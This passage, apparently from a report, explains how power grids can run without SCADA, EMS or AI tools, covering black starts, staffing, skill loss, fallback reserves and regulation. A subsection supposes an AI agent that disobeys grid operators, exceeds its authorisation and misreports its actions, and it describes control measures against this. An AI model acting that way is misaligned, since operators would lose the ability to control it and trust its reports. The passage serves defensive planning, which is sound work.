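American utilities have since begun to prepare plans for running the grid without digital systems, called Supplemental Operating Strategies or, informally, the "MacGyver Project". According to Kauffman, in *The 'MacGyver Project'*, these include keeping pistol-grip handles, which let a person at a substation open or close a circuit. Senator Risch's office (2019) promoted a bill for a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would test analogue devices that could isolate the most critical controls. Congress passed a version of it that December as part of the annual defence bill.

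### The layers of fallback

A company that loses its main control room usually moves to a backup control centre first. In North America, NERC's standard EOP-008 requires system operators to have a plan for this and to complete the move within two hours. They must test the plan every year, and the main and backup systems must not depend on each other.

A backup centre protects well against a fire or a power failure in one building. It helps much less if both centres run the same faulty program, as FirstEnergy's two servers did, or if an intruder has reached both.

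If neither centre works, operators can telephone power stations and substations. In Ukraine, the attackers anticipated this and scheduled a telephone system's backup power to switch off.

Even when the phones work, calls carry little information. Suppose staff at 400 substations each phone in their readings every 15 minutes, and each call takes one minute. Taking the calls would occupy about 27 people continuously, and each reading would be 15 minutes old by the time the next one replaced it. SCADA typically supplies new readings every few seconds.

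Governors, voltage regulators and relays keep working without messages from a control room. But EPRI notes that engineers usually coordinate these devices only when they design and install them. The devices can keep a grid stable for some time if its layout is one the engineers planned for, but they can't coordinate a new response after the grid splits in two or loses a major line.

### The FERC study of 2017

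The attack in Ukraine also prompted American regulators to ask whether utilities could restart a blacked-out grid without SCADA or an EMS. FERC (2017) studied this with NERC and its regional bodies. Eight organisations, which FERC did not name, volunteered to take part. FERC had chosen organisations with major responsibilities for the high-voltage grid and experience of blackouts, hurricanes or severe winter weather.

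All eight said they could carry out their restoration plans without either system. They would send people to the substations to operate switches and read meters. The generators that start first don't need SCADA, and neither do the staff who reconnect separate parts of the grid. Power station operators would control the frequency and report it by phone.

In the control room, staff would mark paper diagrams or move coloured pins to show which lines were live. Most of the organisations had spreadsheets to track how much demand they had reconnected and how much reserve remained. State estimation and contingency analysis would stop, but early in a restart there is little live network for them to analyse. Engineers would use studies from past drills, or type the readings received by phone into a separate computer model. One organisation hoped to update such a model every few hours.

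The participants expected several things to slow them down:

- Every switching step that SCADA would normally perform in seconds needs a person on site and a phone call.
- Traffic could keep crews from reaching substations. One organisation had arranged for helicopters.
- Mobile networks may be overloaded, and satellite phones have limited capacity and a delay that makes conversation awkward.
- Most substations have no food, and many have no water or toilet, so crews need supplies and relief.
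- Contingency analysis becomes much more important as separate areas join up, and manual substitutes may then be too slow.

These answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because FERC selected organisations it considered competent, and they described plans that nobody had tested on a dead grid. Most had not practised a restart without SCADA in their restoration drills. The study is good evidence that large utilities have thought about the problem, but it does not include a measured time for a manual restoration, and smaller utilities may be less prepared.

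### How many people it takes

Suppose that a company wants one person at each of 400 substations around the clock. A week has 168 hours. After holidays, sickness and training, an employee on a normal schedule might work about 34 hours a week, so each post needs

168 / 34 ≈ 5 employees

and 400 posts need about 2,000. In an emergency, two people could cover each post in 12-hour shifts, which reduces the total to 800. But each of them would work 84 hours a week without a day off. A company might manage that for several days, but hardly for the months that manual operation lasted in Ukraine.

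FERC's participants said they wouldn't need to staff every substation. One had divided its substations into bases staffed at all hours, sites that crews would visit on set routes, and minor sites that crews would inspect only if necessary. If 80 of the 400 substations needed permanent staff, the company would need 160 people in an emergency and 400 for long-term operation, plus the visiting crews.

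Many companies would have to borrow these people from construction and line maintenance. Such workers know how to stay safe around high voltage but may never have read a substation's meters for a dispatcher. After a drill, one participant began planning refresher training for them. Companies would also struggle to keep up normal maintenance while so many of their maintenance staff were watching meters.

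### Black start

A black start means restarting a dead grid from generators that need no outside power. Most power stations can't start alone, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity before the turbine can turn. A hydroelectric plant needs much less, and some gas turbines have a diesel engine to start them.

1. Operators find out what has failed and open breakers, so that the first generator won't have to supply a whole region at once.
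2. A black-start generator starts and holds the frequency at its normal value by itself.
3. Crews connect a line from this generator to a larger power station. This route is called a cranking path.
4. They reconnect small blocks of customers to give the generator a steady load and to keep the voltage from rising too high on nearly empty lines.
5. The larger power station starts, and the live area, called an island, grows. Nuclear plants, which need outside power for safety systems, and the compressors on gas pipelines have priority.
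6. Specially trained staff connect islands to one another once their frequency and voltage match and their alternating cycles are in step.
7. Operators reconnect the remaining customers and return to normal dispatch and AGC.

Step 4 is delicate because the island has so little inertia. Suppose that the first generator is rated at 100 MVA, with an H of 3 seconds, and a crew connects 10 MW of customers. The frequency starts to fall at

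50 × 10 / (2 × 3 × 100) ≈ 0.83 Hz per second

On the 30,000 MVA grid in the earlier example, the same 10 MW would change the frequency 400 times more slowly. After a long outage, customers may draw far more power than usual, because their heaters and refrigerators all start together. If the block drew 20 MW instead of 10, the frequency would fall twice as fast. The crew therefore has to wait for staff at the power station to confirm that the generator has recovered before connecting the next block, and without SCADA they have to do this by phone each time.

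#### Systems that need each other

Restoration depends on services that themselves need electricity.

| What restoration needs | How a blackout threatens it | Usual stopgap |
|---|---|---|
| Control rooms | Computers, lights and cooling lose power | Permanent backup generators |
| Telephones | Exchanges and mobile masts lose power | Batteries, the utility's own radio, satellite phones |
| Substation relays and breaker controls | Battery chargers stop | Batteries that last at least eight hours |
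| Diesel for backup generators | Pumps at fuel depots stop | Tanks on site, priority contracts |
| Gas for power stations | Electric compressors on pipelines stop | Early reconnection of the compressors |

Participants in FERC's study estimated that recovery from a widespread blackout could take more than a day even with SCADA, so an eight-hour substation battery may run out long before crews finish. Some participants had installed generators at the substations on their cranking paths, and several had portable ones. Crews can also make a battery last longer by switching off whatever the substation doesn't need.

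The weak points can be small details. One organisation pointed out that a priority contract for diesel is useless if the depot has no power to fill its trucks or to open the electric garage door they are parked behind.

All the participants wanted control over their communication systems where possible, and most thought it important to own them. A speaker quoted by the National Academies considered utility-owned networks more resilient than commercial ones, and recalled that utilities helped telecommunications companies recover after Hurricane Katrina. But a utility-owned network may connect to computers that an attacker has entered, so owning it protects mainly against congestion and power loss.

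### Restart times, with and without an attacker

After the blackout of 28 April 2025, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. That was fast for a loss of 31,500 MW. But the operators had working control rooms, no attacker was interfering, and Spain could draw power from France and Morocco. These times are closer to a best case than a forecast for a grid without computers. ENTSO-E's panel recommended compulsory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to a generator's voltage regulator or protection.

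An attacker who is still in the network makes every step less certain. A screen may show a breaker as open when it is closed, and a substation that crews have just restored may lose power again. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme on this problem, called RADICS, from 2016 to 2020. It aimed to make a black start possible within seven days of an attack too severe for the utilities' own recovery plans.

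DARPA held several of the programme's exercises on Plum Island, a government research site off Long Island. Utility staff tried to restart a small, isolated grid there while a team of hackers attacked it. Security specialists tested tools for measuring the grid's condition without relying on the utility's own sensors, setting up an emergency communication network, and finding malicious software in control equipment.

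The exercises were more realistic than a tabletop discussion because participants had to energise real equipment, but the grid was tiny and everyone knew the date in advance. The exercises can't show that a whole region would meet the seven-day target. The outage in GovAI's $100 billion scenario lasts about seven days, so even a restoration that met the target could come too late to prevent losses on that scale.

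Utilities may slow a restart on purpose. FERC's participants said that if they weren't sure they had removed the cause of a cyberattack, they might keep restored areas as separate islands, so that a second attack would black out only one of them. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) also suggests running in islands while staff replace damaged equipment. (E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information.) The report also recommends keeping clean copies of software and settings, so that staff can rebuild computers they no longer trust. But ordinary faults are more dangerous in an island, because it has less inertia and fewer spare generators than the full grid.

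### Loss of manual skill

Lee and Conway credit Ukraine's quick recovery largely to operators who still knew how to run their systems manually. Operators may lose this knowledge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation deprives people of the practice they need to take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Operators take over only in abnormal conditions, which require more skill than routine control did. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills gained through years of manual work, which later generations won't have. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so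 the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

No published study appears to measure this loss among grid operators. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

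A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. Doctors found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

If grid operators resemble Casner's pilots, a technician will probably remember how to close a breaker. The greater risk is in the control room, where someone has to work out the state of the grid from phone calls and notice when two reports conflict.

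Simulators and drills, the usual reply to Bainbridge, let operators practise handling a blackout, which most will never face at work. But utilities generally run their restoration drills on simulators that reproduce the normal SCADA and EMS screens, so operators mostly practise with the tools they would lose if the computers failed. FERC suggested switching off the simulator's remote control and monitoring, so that operators would give instructions by phone and training staff would enter each step to show how the grid would respond.

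A few of the organisations in the study had tried such drills by 2016. They found they needed better forms for recording meter readings, more training for staff in unfamiliar roles, and security escorts for crews. Bainbridge accepted simulators too, but noted that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She therefore wanted training to teach general strategies instead of specific responses, and suggested that operators take manual control briefly in each shift. A utility could do this with a substation on a quiet day at little risk. It couldn't do the same with a whole grid, so it still needs drills that include field crews as well as the control room.

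### What people can replace

| Function | Substitute without the usual software | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing breakers | A person at the substation | Travel time and staff |
| SCADA readings | Meter readings by phone | Old and incomplete data |
| AGC | Governors, and calls to power stations | Larger frequency errors |
| Unit commitment and dispatch | A simpler plan with more reserve | Higher cost |
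| Contingency analysis | Earlier studies or a separate model | Results may be hours old |
| Protection relays | Older electromechanical relays, if still installed | No person is fast enough |
| Inverter control | None | The inverter can't work without its software |

In the first five rows, people can keep a grid running if it changes slowly and they leave wide safety margins. People can't do a relay's job, because no one can clear a short circuit in 80 milliseconds. But older relay designs use coils and moving parts instead of a computer, and some utilities still have them.

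An inverter has no such predecessor. Its software switches electronic components on and off thousands of times a second to turn a solar panel's direct current into alternating current. A technician can disconnect the inverter or reload its software, but can't do the switching by hand. An inverter that loses only its internet connection can keep running on its stored settings, but if its software is corrupted, the panel supplies no power.

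Most inverters also need a live grid to follow, so they can't begin a black start. Newer grid-forming inverters can create their own voltage, so batteries equipped with them can restart a dead network, but these inverters rely on software too.

An old coal or hydro plant can often run for a while with an operator at its local controls. A grid that gets most of its power through inverters, as Spain's did on the morning of its blackout, has no such manual fallback. Its owners need either clean copies of the inverters' software and a way to reload thousands of units, or enough conventional plants and grid-forming batteries to supply essential customers until the inverters work again.

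## Switching off AI that helps run the grid

An operator can stop an AI program in a second, but the grid is safe without it only once something else has taken over its work and operators have checked that the grid could still lose a line or a power station without exceeding a limit. This can take seconds or years, depending on what the AI did and how much of its older way of working the company kept.

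Switching off an AI tool is usually a much smaller step than losing every computer, which would force a company back to phone calls and manual switching. SCADA, the EMS and the relays keep running. But operators may still have little time, because the switch-off succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to take over < time until the grid reaches a limit

The stop command itself adds almost nothing to the left-hand side. In Texas in February 2021, the right-hand side was nine minutes once the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz.

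### What takes over

An advisory tool is the easiest kind of AI to switch off. The assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek grid can't operate equipment, so switching it off changes nothing on the grid at that moment. Operators go back to searching through several dashboards under time pressure, which the tool was meant to spare them. They also have to review the advice they have already followed, since a line they opened on the tool's advice at 9 am may still be open at noon.

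When operators switch off an AI forecast that feeds dispatch, they need a replacement, because the dispatch program can't run without a figure for expected demand. If an older forecasting program has kept running in the background, its figures can go into the next dispatch calculation, about five minutes later. Rebuilding a retired program could take days. Meanwhile, staff can assume that the next few minutes will resemble the last few, which works well for demand on a quiet night but badly for solar power under broken cloud. Switching off the AI at noon also doesn't change which plants started that morning, and those were chosen partly using its forecast from the day before.

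Closed-loop control of many devices is the hardest to stop safely, because switching off the AI can cause the kind of disturbance that operators feared from it. Suppose an AI coordinates 200,000 home batteries of 5 kW each, all supplying power during the evening peak. If they stop within a second, the grid loses 1,000 MW. On the earlier example grid, the frequency would start falling at 0.21 Hz per second. If the batteries instead return to a normal setting of recharging in the evening, the loss is 2,000 MW and the frequency falls twice as fast.

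If the fleet winds down over 20 minutes, the change is only 50 MW per minute, which AGC and dispatch can follow. Batteries that have lost their internet connection won't receive the stop command, so engineers can give every command an expiry time. When new commands stop arriving, each battery waits a random time, then returns to its stored settings. But a harmful command also stays in force until it expires.

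| AI tool | What takes over | How fast | What the grid loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory tool | Operators with their usual displays and studies | At once | The operators' time |
| Forecast that feeds dispatch | An older forecast, or an estimate by staff | Minutes if the older forecast is still running, otherwise hours or days | Accuracy, so operators need more reserve |
| Closed-loop control of many devices | Settings stored in each device | Seconds to minutes | Coordination between devices, and perhaps their output |

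### How dependence grows

All three tools are easier to switch off in their first month than after five years. At first the company still has its old margins, its old software and the people who used it. As the AI proves reliable, keeping any of these starts to look like a waste of money.

Suppose a system has 50 GW of demand and a typical forecast error of 3%, or 1,500 MW. If its operators hold three times the typical error in reserve to cover forecast errors, they need 4,500 MW. If AI cuts the typical error to 2%, or 1,000 MW, the reserve falls to 3,000 MW. At a reserve price of $10 per megawatt for each hour, the company saves $15,000 an hour, or about $131 million a year.

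If operators now switch the AI off, the typical error returns to 1,500 MW and they need 4,500 MW of reserve again. They have 3,000 MW, and a coal plant that takes hours to start can't supply the missing 1,500 MW in minutes.

Customers don't necessarily lose power immediately, because the reserve still covers twice the typical error. If errors follow a bell curve with the typical error as its standard deviation, demand would exceed the forecast by more than the reserve 2.3% of the time instead of 0.13%, or about 200 hours a year instead of 12. Large errors may be more common than a bell curve predicts, so both figures could be too low. However, the AI's last forecast stays useful for a while, unless operators switched the AI off because they no longer trusted its forecasts.

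How long the gap lasts depends on what the company kept. Batteries could cover it while slower plants start, although supplying 1,500 MW for four hours would take 6,000 MWh of stored energy. Gas turbines and customers who have agreed to cut their demand could also help. But if the slower plants closed because everyone stopped paying for their reserve, the gap will last until someone builds replacements.

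Companies can also lose the manual skills and software they would need to replace the AI. A forecasting program that nobody has run for two years may not account for the solar farms built since then. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies in seven countries wrote, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It advises companies to list their AI components and any other components that rely on them. Otherwise, a company may discover only after switching off the AI that its maintenance schedule or battery program was using the AI's output.

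The grid company may also connect equipment that only the AI can coordinate. Suppose a local transformer has 40 MW to spare for car chargers of 7 kW each. If up to half of the chargers might run at once, the company can connect about 11,000. If an AI staggers the charging so that no more than a fifth run at once, it can connect 28,000. When the AI stops, half of the 28,000 chargers could run at once and draw 98 MW, and protective equipment would disconnect the transformer and everyone it supplies.

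In this example the company could avoid the danger by having each charger default to a limit of 1.4 kW whenever it stops receiving commands. All 28,000 chargers would then draw 39 MW, and drivers would get about 14 kilowatt-hours in ten hours, enough for perhaps 80 kilometres. But the company has to set this limit when it installs the chargers, while the AI is still working well and the limit seems unnecessary.

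Utility Dive reports that National Grid uses a system called GridCARE in New York to free up connection capacity for large customers. The company can later switch off such a tool without consequences if it only finds spare capacity that engineers then confirm. But if a data centre's connection is safe only while software limits its demand, the company has to keep that software or a substitute running for as long as the data centre operates.

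### When something is already wrong

#### A fault that staff notice late

Some faults are hard to detect because they are smaller than a forecast's ordinary errors. Suppose a forecast has a typical error of 1,000 MW, and a fault makes it 500 MW too low on average. No single day's error would look unusual. If each day provides one independent comparison, the uncertainty in the average error after n days is 1,000/√n MW, so the fault is twice as large as the uncertainty only after 16 days.

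Running a second forecast alongside the first would reveal the fault sooner, because both depend on the same weather and share much of their error. If the difference between them normally varies by 400 MW, the fault becomes clear after about three days.

By the time operators switch off an AI that makes faulty forecasts, they have acted on those forecasts many times. Switching it off doesn't recharge a battery or bring back a plant that closed for maintenance in a week when the AI forecast low demand, so operators have to check which earlier decisions are still in effect. Going back to an older copy of the AI may not help if developers trained that copy on data from the faulty period. CISA and its partners recommend keeping a record of a known good state, so that staff know what to restore. They also recommend setting thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, which would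 spare staff from debating each bad result.

#### A fallback that uses the same data

If an attacker has altered the measurements, switching off the AI may change very little. Suppose false readings make solar output look 500 MW higher than it is. The AI and the older method both use those readings to forecast solar power, so both forecasts would be too high. Operators who saw them agree would be falsely reassured.

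Operators then need data from another source, such as a separate frequency meter, a neighbouring company's readings or a phone call to staff at a substation. CISA also advises companies to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. That would make it harder for someone who had taken over the AI to reach the equipment, but it wouldn't correct false readings.

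#### A supplier that withdraws

A utility doesn't always choose when its AI stops. The supplier may go bankrupt, end the contract or lose its data centre, and a government can order companies to remove equipment. Some control devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, according to CISA.

Unlike a contract that ends with six months' notice, a cloud failure gives a company no time to prepare, and it can affect many utilities at once. Each might plan to borrow power from its neighbours, but neighbours that have lost the same forecast may be keeping their spare power for themselves.

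CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their product can run on the company's own premises without constant access to the supplier's cloud. Contracts should also state when the operator can disable AI features, and leave that control with the operator. These questions are much easier to settle before a purchase.

#### An AI that may be acting against instructions

There appears to be no public case of an AI deliberately disobeying the people who run a grid. But in tests during 2026, AI agents did things they weren't authorised to do, so a company that gives an agent control of equipment should plan for the possibility that it will disobey.

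When an AI has an ordinary fault, operators might let it wind down the batteries it controls or hand over one area at a time. If they suspect it of working against them, they can't rely on it to do this or trust its account of what it has done. It may also hold passwords for other systems. It is safer to block its commands first, at a gateway it can't change, and then cancel its accounts and stop the program. The devices themselves, or separate conventional software, have to carry out the gradual wind-down.

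Investigators will then want to know which commands came from the AI. CISA advises logging the AI's actions under an identity that no person or other machine uses. If the AI has been using an operator's account, its commands will be hard to tell from the operator's.

### Reasons to leave it running

Switching off an AI in an emergency can do harm, because the grid may already be short of reserve and the operators may be dealing with a storm. FirstEnergy's staff faced a similar choice with conventional software in 2003 and decided not to restart their control system.

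Whether to switch off the AI depends on how likely it is to be faulty and how dangerous switching it off would be. Suppose a faulty AI would have a 10% chance of causing a blackout in the next hour, and a sound one would have none. If switching it off carries a 5% chance of a blackout, operators should do it only if they think a fault is more likely than not. If preparation reduces that risk to 0.5%, they should switch it off if they think the chance of a fault is more than 5%. Nobody can estimate such numbers precisely during an emergency, but a good fallback matters even when the AI is probably fine, because it lets operators act on a suspicion.

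They can also leave the AI partly in control by limiting how much it may change in one step, requiring approval for each action, or holding its last settings while they check them. Holding the last settings works for minutes at most if demand is changing quickly.

Conventional software is already as hard to remove as AI, so AI doesn't create the problem of dependence. Nobody can calculate a large grid's unit commitment by hand, and an inverter does nothing without its program. But most AI tools now supplement conventional software that still works, so companies can fall back on that software unless they retire it. Engineers can also usually read a conventional program's rules and repair a particular error, which is much harder with a neural network.

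The objection is a better reason to be strict with both kinds of software than to excuse AI. NERC sets a two-hour limit for moving to a backup control centre, but there appears to be no similar deadline for starting to work without an AI tool.

### What a usable fallback needs

A fallback first needs enough physical reserve. The company in the 50 GW example could hold 3,000 MW and pay for another 1,500 MW that can start quickly. Holding the whole 4,500 MW at all times would give up everything the better forecast had saved. If the company arranges less than 4,500 MW in total, it should know how long the shortage would last and which customers it would cut off.

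The fallback also has to be running, or at least ready to run, on data that the AI can't alter. If staff run an older forecasting program every day, they can check how accurate it still is, whereas a program left unused may fail when they need it.

Operators can find out how long the change takes only by running a drill. They could switch off the AI on a quiet day, and later on a busy one, and measure the time until the grid could again survive the next failure. On those days they would hold the full 4,500 MW of reserve. At $10 per megawatt-hour, the extra 1,500 MW would cost $360,000 a day. Twelve such days a year would cost about $4.3 million, or 3% of the $131 million the AI saves each year. The drills would also keep the extra plants in use and give staff practice.

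Wills, a reliability specialist at NAES, which runs power plants, writes in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants* that operators should know when an AI's results are unreliable, how to check them against other sensors, and how to carry on without the AI. A drill can test all of this, provided the organisers sometimes give the AI a subtle fault without announcing it.

Finally, someone on shift must have the authority to switch the AI off without first calling a manager or the supplier. An operator who fears blame for millions of dollars in extra costs may wait too long. Written thresholds also ease this fear, because an operator who acts on one is following a rule the company has already accepted.

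### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding duty. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include safety components used to manage and operate the electricity supply. The person in charge must be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Mylonas and colleagues designed their assistant's approval rule partly to meet these oversight duties. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for electricity until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

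Even then, the Act may leave gaps. A program can halt safely but leave the grid 1,500 MW short of reserve. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, so a demand forecast used to schedule power stations may not count as one.

The guidance from CISA and its partners covers more of the problem, but it is voluntary. The agencies advise companies to make sure every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI in their emergency plans. They also urge caution with AI that acts directly on equipment, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They think language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They set no time limit for returning to the older method and don't specify how much spare capacity a company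 should keep.

The consultant Tom Alrich writes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that NERC's mandatory security standards don't mention AI. He argues that nobody can fully audit a language model or permanently fix its errors, so it should never control the high-voltage grid. His demand for complete certainty is too strict, since relays and people also make mistakes. More usefully, he points out that the standards apply to systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes, and he thinks a model that only advises an authorised person falls outside them. A company might argue the same about a forecast whose errors take hours to do harm. Alrich sees little risk in advice unless people follow it blindly, but operators under pressure may come close to doing so.

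A Montana bill introduced in January 2025 would have required private companies that use AI to manage critical infrastructure to be able to shut the AI down, but legislators removed that clause. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* quotes the clause, under which a company had to be able to "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". As introduced, the bill would also have required companies to review their risk policies every year and include fallback mechanisms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*.

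The governor signed the amended bill on 16 April 2025. The enacted text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), doesn't require shutdowns, although Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under a title that mentions them. The Act requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the company writes after it has put the AI into service. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The policy is required only where AI makes or strongly influences a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. Most of the Act limits the government's power to restrict private use of computers.

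On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI use in their operations, and their policies for managing it, within 60 days. The utilities must then report twice a year, and the commission will use the reports to decide what rules it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). An official at the state's Department of Public Service called possible failures of these systems "a new risk category". The first reports were due in mid-November, but there appears to be no public account of them.

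So far, regulators and utilities have named uses such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone pictures of trees near power lines. Utility Dive reports that the commission will compare the utilities' procedures with accepted frameworks for managing AI. Neither article mentions a requirement for utilities to show that they can work without their AI tools. The inventory may also miss the forecasts that matter most for reserve, because a separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, dispatches the state's power stations and answers mainly to federal regulators.

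Connecticut may follow. In October 2026 its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked state regulators to examine whether AI helps manage electric, gas and water systems (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). Tong said the state's utilities were certainly using AI but the extent was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The review he wants would record how much human oversight each system has.
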